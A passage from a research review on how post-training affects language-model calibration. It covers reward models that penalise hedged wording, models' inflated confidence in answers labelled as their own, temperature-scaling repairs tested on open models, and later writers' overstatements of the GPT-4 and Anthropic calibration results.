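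They looked for the source of the preference in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project, by using it to score replies that differed only in wording.

| Wording | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's ...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Confident ("I'm certain it's ...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's ...") | −1.86 | 10% |

If these scores convert to preferences by the formula that Bai and colleagues used, the reward model predicts that people would choose a plain reply over a hedged one 99.7% of the time and over an openly confident one 96% of the time. Training on this reward would therefore mostly produce plain answers. The last column comes from an experiment in which 25 people had to decide whether to trust an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on a plain answer almost as often as on one that claimed certainty, so plain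 answers are still a problem.

The human preferences used to train this reward model showed a much weaker bias against hedging. In the comparison data, which included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected replies and 4.5% of the chosen ones. The reward model seems to have amplified this slight bias into a heavy penalty, although the test replies were very short and unlike most of its training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reward models may behave differently.

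Zhou and colleagues could make a rough before-and-after comparison because OpenAI still sold access to some of its older models. They treated three GPT-3 models as a base model, a model after supervised fine-tuning and a model after RLHF. The first two hedged more often than they used confident wording, and the RLHF model did the reverse. The Llama 2 base and chat models differed in the same way. Post-training appears to make both models' probabilities and their wording more confident, and developers would need to correct each separately.

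### Newer models and their own answers

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested newer models than these 2023 ones. These were six open models with available base versions (two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2.

The researchers also tested whether input format had skewed earlier comparisons. Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's, while base models receive plain text. Some of the apparent damage from post-training might therefore come from the format, so they ran each post-trained model on MMLU with and without the template.

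| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, no template | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
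| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 percentage points to the error and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose in every case, so a drop in accuracy does not explain the overconfidence. The template accounted for only about a sixth of the total increase on these open models, which is reassuring for researchers testing closed products, because they have to use the chat format.

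The errors in the table are probably top-choice errors, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that they counted all four options of each question, as OpenAI did. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time, and a completely certain model with that accuracy would have an all-choice error of only 0.21. The reported error is 0.421, which is twice that and almost exactly the top-choice error such a model would have. Its Brier score of 0.416 is also too high for an all-choice average. Comparing the table with all-choice figures from OpenAI's plots would therefore make the newer models look about twice as bad as they are. The comparison between base and post-trained versions is unaffected as long as both were measured the same way.

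In a second experiment, the researchers asked each model how confident it was in each option separately. When the models gave percentages, the average error was 0.39 for the base versions and 0.61 for the post-trained versions with the template. These figures look far worse than Tian and colleagues' because Tian's team asked only about the model's best guess. A model can do well on that test and still fail to recognise that other answers are wrong. In the second experiment, a model that replied "90%" to all four options would have an error of 0.65, since only a quarter of the options are right.

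The main finding of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues was that models expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the six open models gave the assistant's answers higher confidence by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage, and by 27 points when they chose from a scale of words. Because the answers were identical, the extra confidence can't reflect greater accuracy, and calibration got worse. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options.

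To test the model's "own" answers, the researchers put each option in the assistant's part of the conversation, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The experiment therefore shows that models express more confidence in text labelled as theirs, but they may treat an answer they have just worked out differently. The wording of the prompts also varied slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Even so, the practical advice is easy to follow, since it only involves showing the model its answer as if a user had written it and then asking for a confidence.

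GPT-5.2 showed the same bias. Its stated percentages were 11 points higher for answers in the assistant's part, and its calibration error was 8.7 points higher. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give the difference in error between the two prompts but not the error under either one, so the experiment doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-5.2 was. It is still a good example of how outside researchers can study a finished product without control over its training, by varying the prompt and holding everything else constant.

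### What laboratories have reported since GPT-4

Only the laboratories can compare a closed frontier model's calibration before and after post-training, and they seem to have stopped publishing the comparison. For the September 2026 position paper *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, two researchers checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The paper names OpenAI's GPT-4 report as a notable exception whose practice later releases did not continue.

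The paper presents its review as an illustration and says it may have missed isolated cases. The review also doesn't cover the newest models, such as the GPT-6 family, so it can't rule out a recent exception. Still, the omission of calibration scores is striking because they are easy to compute. A score needs only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each question, and most of the tests in these reports already supply both. The paper argues that calibration keeps getting worse in training because developers improve what they measure.

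AI laboratories also publish related figures. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on hallucinations, and Anthropic reports how often Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

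If that net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. This is useful information about calibration only around 50% confidence, because under such a score a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The score doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance.

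## Experiments on open models: what causes the loss and whether temperature repairs it

Researchers can download an open base model and its later versions, ask each the same questions, and see where calibration gets worse, which they can't do with closed products. They can also test whether the temperature Anthropic used improves calibration in models that Anthropic didn't train.

### Studies disagree about which stage does the damage

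Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked the calibration of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, they used either Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They trained for three passes through the data and measured ECE with ten bins on MMLU, next-word prediction and facts from Wikipedia.

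Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse on all three tasks, and in almost every case more epochs made it worse. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because its 52,000 examples were all generated from 175 seed tasks and resemble one another. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration deteriorated quickly after that.

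They then trained the Alpaca model for three epochs with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and its ECE did not rise significantly. However, they ran PPO with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In the supervised stage, LoRA had kept the rise in ECE to around 0.001 with each further epoch, so the PPO result may be due to LoRA rather than evidence that reinforcement learning leaves calibration intact. Also, GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model.

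Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

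They sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question rather than using lettered options. They then grouped the answers that meant the same thing and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model is 70% confident. This avoids any quirk of the A-to-D format, but it means their result and Zhu's concern different probabilities.

A third comparison found that supervised fine-tuning and PPO with human preferences both harmed calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU's validation questions after each stage. Each stage raised the models' confidence, whether or not accuracy also rose.

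| | Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Source of the confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | ECE rose, more with each epoch | No significant change (PPO with LoRA) | Probability of the next token |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Much better calibrated than after DPO | Significantly miscalibrated (DPO) | Agreement among 50 sampled answers |
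| He and colleagues | Llama 7B | Confidence rose | Confidence rose further (PPO) | Probability of the answer letter |

Models can evidently lose calibration without reinforcement learning. He and colleagues also tested Vicuna, which its developers made from Llama by supervised fine-tuning on conversations with ChatGPT. With five example questions in the prompt, the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna was overconfident on MMLU, while its base model was well calibrated.

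The experiments on open models matter more for interpreting GPT-4's results than those of Anthropic's policies, which had no ordinary supervised stage. GPT-4 went through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the experiments show that either could have worsened its calibration.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a format

A low probability for "B" can mean that the model doubts B, or that it was going to start its reply with some other word. He and colleagues separate the two:

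$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the reply and $F$ its format, such as starting with a letter. If a model starts with a letter 30% of the time, and picks B in 60% of those cases, the probability of B as the next token is only 18%. To remove most of the uncertainty about format, they ended some prompts with an opening bracket, which a letter naturally follows.

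Chat models' reluctance to answer with a bare letter could in principle have distorted both laboratories' results. With He and colleagues' plain-text prompts, however, the base models were the ones that rarely started with a letter, which made them look underconfident. Adding five example questions fixed this, and the base models' probabilities were then well calibrated. The post-trained models usually did start with a letter, and they were overconfident about the answers themselves, with or without the bracket and with or without examples.

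He and colleagues then asked whether training could change the format alone. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama on an unrelated task, judging whether two Quora questions were duplicates, and tested it on MMLU. In one version they computed the training loss only on the opening bracket, so the model learned how to start its reply but not which letter to choose. In another they computed it only on the letter, and in a third on both.

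The model trained on the bracket had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU with no examples as the base model had with five. Both models trained on letters were overconfident on MMLU because they had learned to choose between two letters on a quite different task.

That transfer only partly explains why training on conversations should affect exam answers, which Anthropic's account leaves unexplained. Both of He and colleagues' tasks used lettered options, so they were more alike than conversations and exam questions are.

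The bracket method also has a narrow use because no single token marks the format in ordinary conversation, and He and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

### Why supervised training sometimes preserves calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that the supervised model would stay better calibrated. Their proof extends Błasiok and colleagues' relabelling result from fixed categories to the meanings of whole answers, so that an adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every phrasing of the model's most likely answer together.

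The rest of the argument is a conjecture that pre-training already makes any adjustment that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, which is a proper scoring rule, so it should keep a model calibrated too. RLHF and DPO use other objectives, and the theory implies neither that they preserve calibration nor that they must harm it.

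In more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through maths problems, as the theory implies, since a model can't predict its answer before doing the working. In this case they were underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. A base model's good calibration therefore depends on how it is asked. OpenAI's plots and Anthropic's charts both concern immediate answers.

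He and colleagues make a theoretical argument that seems to contradict this one. They reason that the loss in supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards complete certainty because each example gives a single response. But log loss still favours calibrated probabilities when a model can't tell the questions apart, so one answer per example isn't enough to cause overconfidence. Complete certainty minimises the loss only if the model can recognise the individual examples, which it can do by memorising them.

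The results of Zhu and colleagues fit that explanation. Extra epochs harmed calibration, while LoRA, which limits how much a model can memorise, did little harm. They also found that longer training improved calibration during pre-training, when a model sees mostly new text.

Memorisation doesn't easily explain the Quora experiment, because He and colleagues used LoRA there too, to prevent overfitting. A likelier cause is the change of task. A model that learns to judge duplicates with 90% accuracy can be 90% confident about them and perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't learn from that training that exam questions are harder. Nakkiran and colleagues' prediction covers only questions like those in the training data.

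Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested the favourable case, in which the training questions resemble the test questions. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained three copies of it on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, common sense, school maths and trivia. One copy had more supervised fine-tuning, another had DPO, and the third had GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. All three trained on the same data for 1,600 steps. For tasks with open-ended answers, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

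| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training cut the average error by about four fifths. It also improved discrimination, which adjusting the temperature can't do when there are only two options. On trivia, the original model gave 69% of its answers a confidence above 90%, although only 54% were right. Almost none of its confidences fell between 10% and 90%, but most did after supervised training.

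The study is better evidence about how to repair calibration than about what causes its loss. It includes no base model, so it can't show how much the original post-training had reduced calibration. The researchers also trained and tested on the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that a short supervised stage would calibrate a model on new kinds of questions.

### When error falls after reward training

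The abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* says that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability, but in the table both lowered the ECE and only DPO clearly lost discrimination. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks if a model is right more often but just as confident as before. This roughly accounts for the GRPO result, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. With DPO, ECE fell by 4.6 points but accuracy rose by only 3.1, so something else must have helped.

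The same effect appears in the results of a study of stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions from six datasets and state a confidence from 0 to 10, before and after PPO. They describe PPO as making calibration worse, but their Llama 3 8B model's ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons they list.

On school maths with step-by-step reasoning, for example, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9% and lowered the ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which was 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. This sum rose in all 12 comparisons. PPO raised stated confidence, as Leng and colleagues say, but accuracy usually rose more.

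Leng and colleagues also found a plausible source of the pressure toward overconfidence. They took pairs of identical responses, added a random confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and had reward models score both. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the higher rating, even when people had rejected the response. A policy trained on such scores can therefore get more reward by stating high confidence, however likely its answer is to be correct.

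One of their remedies changes the reward according to the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence statement, and $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores. A response that scores one point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. These adjustments are reversed for a response that scores one point below average.

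This cut the Llama model's ECE on direct answers to common-sense questions from 0.173 after ordinary PPO to 0.046. But the formula is not a proper scoring rule. The reward is linear in $s$, so a fully trained policy would always state 0 or 10, depending on whether it expected to score above average. The improvement must come partly from stopping training well before that point.

The bias resembles the penalty on hedged wording that Zhou and colleagues found in another reward model. Neither the bias nor the penalty directly explains the plots from Anthropic and OpenAI, because those plots show answer probabilities.

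### Anthropic's temperature on another company's model

He et al. ran the most direct test of Anthropic's repair. They applied a temperature of 2.5 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and reported its ECE for each of the 57 MMLU subjects. They compared this with two temperatures fitted separately for each subject on only five questions. One fit used the correct answers, while the other instead brought the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to those of its base model. The figures below are averages across the listed subjects, weighted equally.

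| Temperature | Average ECE | Subjects improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | – |
| 2.5 for every subject | 11.2% | 42 of 57 |
| Fitted to five correct answers | 15.0% | 34 of 57 |
| Fitted to the base model on five questions | 9.6% | 49 of 57 |

A temperature that Anthropic chose for its own policies in 2022 removed more than a third of the calibration error in another company's model. It also did better than a temperature fitted on five questions with known answers. A model's accuracy on five questions can easily come out at 60% or 100% by chance, which shifts the fitted temperature.

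The true error is probably a good deal lower than the remaining 11.2%, because some of that figure is due to chance. In a subject with 100 questions, sorted into ten bins of ten, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of about 11% by chance. Many subjects have more than 100 questions, so chance can't account for the whole 11.2%.

The temperature raised ECE in 15 subjects, including all 11 where it was originally below 10%, and lowered it in every subject where it was originally above 16%. For example, ECE fell from 31.3% to 7.7% in professional law but rose from 7.2% to 23.5% in jurisprudence. The temperature lowers a confidence of 97% to about two thirds, which probably left the model underconfident in subjects where it had been only slightly overconfident.

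The experiment supports Anthropic's repair as a rough correction, but not as a precise one. It may also explain why the repair looked so good in Anthropic's charts. Each chart pooled results from a whole test, and underconfidence on easy subjects can cancel overconfidence on hard ones within a bin. In their study of seven tasks, He and colleagues similarly call a single temperature a strong baseline but find that the best value may differ greatly from task to task.

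### Using the base model as a guide

Fitting a temperature normally requires correct answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. If the base model is well calibrated, its probabilities can replace those answers, as in the last row of the table.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that the simple version of this method, which matches the post-trained model's probabilities to the base model's, makes the post-trained model underconfident. Post-training changes some of a model's answers, usually for the better. On those questions, the base model's probabilities describe its own answer and tend to understate how often the new one is right.

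Suppose the base model gives A 70% and the other options 10% each, while the post-trained model prefers B and rates the other three equally. No temperature can push B below 25%, so the closest match to the base model's 10% is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely. A batch of such questions drags the fitted temperature upwards. (Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the new answer less than an equal share. That is too strong. If the base model's favourite is a close second for the post-trained model, a finite temperature can fit better.)

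One remedy is to fit the temperature only on questions where the base model and its post-trained version choose the same answer. On MMLU, this cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which used the correct answers, reached 9.75%.

A method that doesn't use the answers can beat temperature scaling, which does, because temperature scaling minimises log loss and so needn't give the lowest ECE. The sample may also have been small, since each subject had only about 27 questions if Luo and colleagues used MMLU's own validation set. The margin of 1.15 points is modest, and I would not conclude much from it.

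These figures support the claim behind Anthropic's repair, that post-training leaves enough information in the probabilities for a simple rescaling to correct them. They don't show that a single temperature would work for all 57 subjects, because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate one for each.

The reference model can be unrelated to the post-trained model. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to calibrate OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA's medical questions, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.23% to 6.99%. Outside researchers can therefore calibrate a closed model without access to its base version, as long as the company provides token probabilities.

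### A separate temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, doubted that one temperature could suit all of a model's output. They added a small network that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. The answer to a question with lettered options is a single token, so in effect each question gets its own temperature. As with a single temperature, the model's answer stays the same.

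The table gives the ECE on MMLU, pooled over all subjects.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

For the smallest Llama model, a single temperature removed less than a tenth of the error. This was a harsh test of Anthropic's repair, because Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted every correction on general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, not on exam questions. Most tokens in such text are ordinary connecting words, and few carry a fact or an answer. A temperature that suits the connecting words can be far too low for the letter after "Answer:".

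The per-token method also had a different training objective, which pushed the model's probabilities towards an even spread over the vocabulary wherever its top token was wrong. When trained with either of two more conventional objectives, it reached only 0.226 and 0.149 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama, so part of its advantage came from the objective and not from having many temperatures.

The two methods performed more similarly on TriviaQA. A single temperature cut the 13-billion-parameter Llama's error from 0.150 to 0.065, and the per-token method cut it to 0.061. Neither helped Qwen much. The study therefore shows one limit of Anthropic's repair, which is that a developer can't rely on a temperature fitted on general text to work on exams. The study didn't test whether a temperature fitted on one exam works on another.

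### Where restoring calibration might cost accuracy

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a limit on what any repair can achieve. It defines a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in a "calibratable" regime, where training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. More accurate models are in a "non-calibratable" regime, where perfect calibration requires giving up some accuracy.

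The researchers place most preference-trained models in the calibratable regime. They repair these models' calibration with further supervised training on questions and answers from the relevant field. When they train a model harder, they add a penalty: they sort the questions into bins by confidence, compute the accuracy in each bin, and train the model's confidence towards that accuracy. Across several models and training methods, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%.

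The boundary between the regimes is less firm than their names suggest. If a model is right 80% of the time, giving each of its answers a probability of 80% brings its top-choice ECE to zero without changing its accuracy. So if a network can represent that relabelling, perfect top-choice calibration is possible at any level of accuracy. The trade-off between accuracy and calibration is better understood as something that happens in practice when developers keep fine-tuning for accuracy.

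The training that moves models into the second regime is supervised, so this result doesn't confirm Anthropic's warning that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

The warning remains almost untested. The most direct test would be to fit a temperature at several points during one long run of reinforcement learning and measure the remaining error each time. Zhu and colleagues came closest. Their three epochs of PPO did no further harm, but LoRA may have protected the model. Xie, Liu and Yao ran another 1,600 steps of GRPO on a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and its discrimination held steady. This is weak evidence against the warning, although the reward came from the same tasks they used to test the model.

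### What small models can't settle about GPT-4

Small models can be more overconfident on average because they get more questions wrong. Llama-2-7b-Chat was right on 47% of MMLU, so its average overconfidence could have been as high as 53 points, compared with a limit of about 14 for GPT-4. GPT-4 could not have an error as large as the small model's 0.298 on the full test, so the sizes of the losses in open models can't be used to estimate the size of GPT-4's.

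The training recipes differ as well. Much of the training in these studies lasted a few epochs on tens of thousands of examples, whereas GPT-4's post-training took six months and remains mostly undisclosed. The supervised stage harmed calibration in LLaMA-7B, and DPO harmed it in Mistral-7B, but we can't infer from these results which stage harmed it in GPT-4.

GPT-4o is the closest model to GPT-4 that researchers outside OpenAI have recalibrated. Temperature scaling removed about two thirds of its calibration error on MedMCQA, so it would plausibly have corrected much of GPT-4's miscalibration too. But GPT-4o is a later model with its own post-training, and its temperature came from one medical test.

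## How the two results were read, cited and overstated

Kadavath and colleagues gave their experiment with RLHF policies one paragraph and one figure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has two sentences on calibration and a caption under the plots. Later writers have drawn many conclusions from these short passages, including several claims that neither laboratory made. A few examples can't show how common each mistake is, but comparing them with the sources shows which details later writers left out.

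### Readers who took the plots for stated confidence

In March 2023, a reader in an online discussion of the plots assumed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 a question and then asked how likely its answer was to be right. The reader inferred that the base model reported its chances correctly, while the post-trained model exaggerated them to trick people into giving it a higher reward. Paul Christiano replied that the probabilities were almost certainly the ones the model assigned to the answers themselves. The reader accepted this but still thought something was deeply wrong with RLHF, which now seemed to the reader to write false data into the model's memory.

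The plots also don't show that RLHF taught the models falsehoods. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was almost the same before and after RLHF. Making a model's probabilities more extreme doesn't change how it ranks the options, so a model can become overconfident without learning anything false.

Damien Laird, who blogs about forecasting global catastrophes, had a similar first reaction. Forecasters use calibration plots to check their own predictions, so at a glance post-training seemed to have made GPT-4 a "much, much worse forecaster". He then read Christiano's comments and revised his view in the same post, which he shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He gives the example of asking a chatbot how likely it is that a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The chatbot might answer "90%" while giving that answer a probability of 80%. The 90% is the forecast, but OpenAI plotted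 the same kind of number as the 80%.

Laird noticed that the distinction can disappear when the model only has to answer true or false, because its probability of "true" can then serve as a forecast. The plots would still be weak evidence about forecasting. MMLU questions have settled answers, and a forecaster whose 95% predictions come true only 80% of the time may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

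OpenAI's own description of GPT-4's writing is another reason not to read the plots of letter probabilities as a measure of stated confidence. In the system card, OpenAI says that an early post-trained version hedged excessively and that GPT-4 still tended to hedge at launch. The company worried that this apparent humility might lead users to trust the model too much. It also warned that GPT-4 could present false information in an authoritative tone. The wording could therefore be too cautious or too confident, and the plots could not show either.

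dynomight (2023), in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, tested stated forecasts directly. The test used 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction-market site, and asked GPT-4 to write a probability for each. Events that GPT-4 put at 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened about 60–75% of the time. The stated forecasts were therefore overconfident, but the test had no base model, so it can't show whether post-training made them so.

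In comments on the forum LessWrong, Tao Lin wrote that base models "(in some cases) have perfect calibration" while chat models predict badly. dynomight asked whether this was because training on log loss produces calibrated token probabilities, which then lead to calibrated percentages. Another commenter, Sune, found the step from token probabilities to percentages very surprising. If a base model continued a story about the future many times, the share of continuations in which an event happened might well be calibrated. But a percentage that the model writes is part of the text, and it would be calibrated only if the percentages people write online were calibrated too.

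If people who write "90%" online are right 70% of the time, a base model that imitates them perfectly has calibrated token probabilities, but the "90%" it writes is 20 points too high.

This is a good reason to doubt that base models state calibrated percentages, but the participants treated the calibration as a fact that needed explaining. In reply, dynomight said Sune had shown something "known to be true" to be surprising. Other commenters then linked, as evidence, OpenAI's announcement and the plots in its technical report, which show the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A to D. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later asked base models for percentages, the average calibration error was 0.39.

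One commenter on the post, gwern, also pointed to GPT-4's forecasts in a 2023 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which clustered around 60%. According to the tournament paper, they were not significantly better or worse than putting 50% on every question. Forecasts this close to 50% would be hard to explain if post-training made a model more certain in everything it expresses.

The research papers mostly avoid this confusion. Leng and colleagues distinguish between confidence computed from token probabilities and confidence the model states. They cite both laboratories for the first kind, then test the second. The paper by He and colleagues specifies "logit-based evaluation", the kind both laboratories used.

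Leng and colleagues make a different slip when they cite *Just Ask for Calibration*, by Tian and colleagues, among studies showing that models are overconfident when they state their confidence. This was true of some of the paper's prompts, but the citation doesn't convey its main finding, that stated confidence is usually better calibrated than the model's probabilities.

### From one model and one test to models in general

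In another online discussion, a reader pointed to the plots as evidence that GPT-4 was extremely well calibrated before RLHF. Someone replied that it makes little sense to call a system calibrated without saying on which questions. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated on that set. On a new test made up of the 100 questions it got wrong, its confidence would still be 90%, but its accuracy would be zero.

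Nobody builds a test in exactly this way, but designers sometimes choose questions because they expect models to get them wrong, as with TruthfulQA. The person who replied therefore cautioned against assuming that calibration had also worsened on other questions.

That advice was sound, but in the same reply the writer mistakenly thought that RLHF had greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on "the exact same test". The chart behind this claim shows TruthfulQA scores and appears just before the calibration plots in OpenAI's report. OpenAI gives no accuracy for the MMLU questions in the plots.

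On questions from Manifold, dynomight found GPT-4 well calibrated on sports but "horrendously calibrated" on questions classed as personal, such as whether the person asking would have taken a charity-giving pledge by 1 July. An average over all 5,000 questions so depends on how many of each kind the site's users wrote.

Researchers have generalised from the same limited evidence. Leng and colleagues write that the two laboratories' studies show that RLHF-trained models "tend to exhibit overconfidence". A paper by He and colleagues cites the same two sources and goes further, calling it "established background" that large base models are well calibrated while aligned models are not. In 2023 that background consisted of two plots of one model and an experiment that Kadavath and colleagues themselves called quick.

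He and colleagues then provided much of the evidence needed to justify the phrase. They compared Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, every post-trained model had a higher calibration error than its base model. These results are better evidence that the pattern is general than the two earlier sources are. The same experiments qualify the other half of the "established background", because the base models were often underconfident when the prompt contained no examples.

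The claim that base models are calibrated has broadened in the same way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues write that "empirical studies" show base models are often calibrated, but there they refer only to OpenAI's plots. They could have cited Kadavath and colleagues, who tested base models of four sizes on many tasks. They cite that paper elsewhere as evidence that models carry signals about their own accuracy.

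In 2023, Tian and colleagues described OpenAI's result more cautiously than OpenAI had. OpenAI states in its caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". In their abstract, Tian and colleagues write only that "some studies have suggested" poor calibration in RLHF models, and later that OpenAI had "raised the question" of whether RLHF harms it. They then compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B themselves rather than relying on OpenAI's single result.

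### From post-training to RLHF

OpenAI's caption compares a pre-trained model with a post-trained one. Many later descriptions replace "post-training" with "RLHF" or "reinforcement learning". Tian and colleagues describe OpenAI's finding as evidence that RLHF can worsen calibration, and Kalai and colleagues label the two plots "before" and "after" reinforcement learning.

Anyone who reads only the main text of the technical report could easily make this mistake. OpenAI writes there that it pre-trained the model and then fine-tuned it with RLHF, but doesn't describe a separate supervised stage. It describes that stage in the system card, which is part of the same document, and mentions that the supervised training data included synthetic demonstrations of refusals.

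Supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration in some of the experiments on open models, so a developer who reads that RLHF was responsible might switch to supervised training and expect the problem to disappear. He et al. avoid giving this impression by writing about "aligned" models and testing the training stages separately.

Anthropic's paper supports a claim about RLHF better than OpenAI's does, but its figure has no base model for comparison. When a writer cites both papers together for the claim that RLHF reduces calibration, they seem to confirm each other. Neither paper plots calibration before and after RLHF alone, but together they still make the claim likely.

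### Five references where one would do

Xie and colleagues, who proposed a separate temperature for each token, write in their abstract that recent studies have shown that calibration "degrades significantly" after RLHF. Their introduction cites Anthropic's paper, the GPT-4 report and *Just Ask for Calibration* for this. These are suitable sources, subject to the point about supervised training.

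Their section on related work is less reliable. They write there that the recent literature highlights the loss of calibration after RLHF, and cite five papers, by Lin and colleagues, Park and Caragea, Kadavath and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Kuhn and colleagues. A year earlier, Tian and colleagues had cited the same five papers in the same order to support a different claim, that several studies had examined the calibration of large language models. They added that existing work focused on models not fine-tuned with RLHF, although Kadavath and colleagues had briefly examined RLHF.

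By that account, only one of the five papers is relevant to RLHF, and only in a single paragraph. Eric Mitchell and Chelsea Finn worked on both *Just Ask for Calibration* and the later paper, so the list of citations may have carried over from one to the other while the sentence around it changed. The conclusion is probably still right, since other experiments support it, but citing five papers makes the evidence look much broader than it was.

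### What became of Anthropic's temperature

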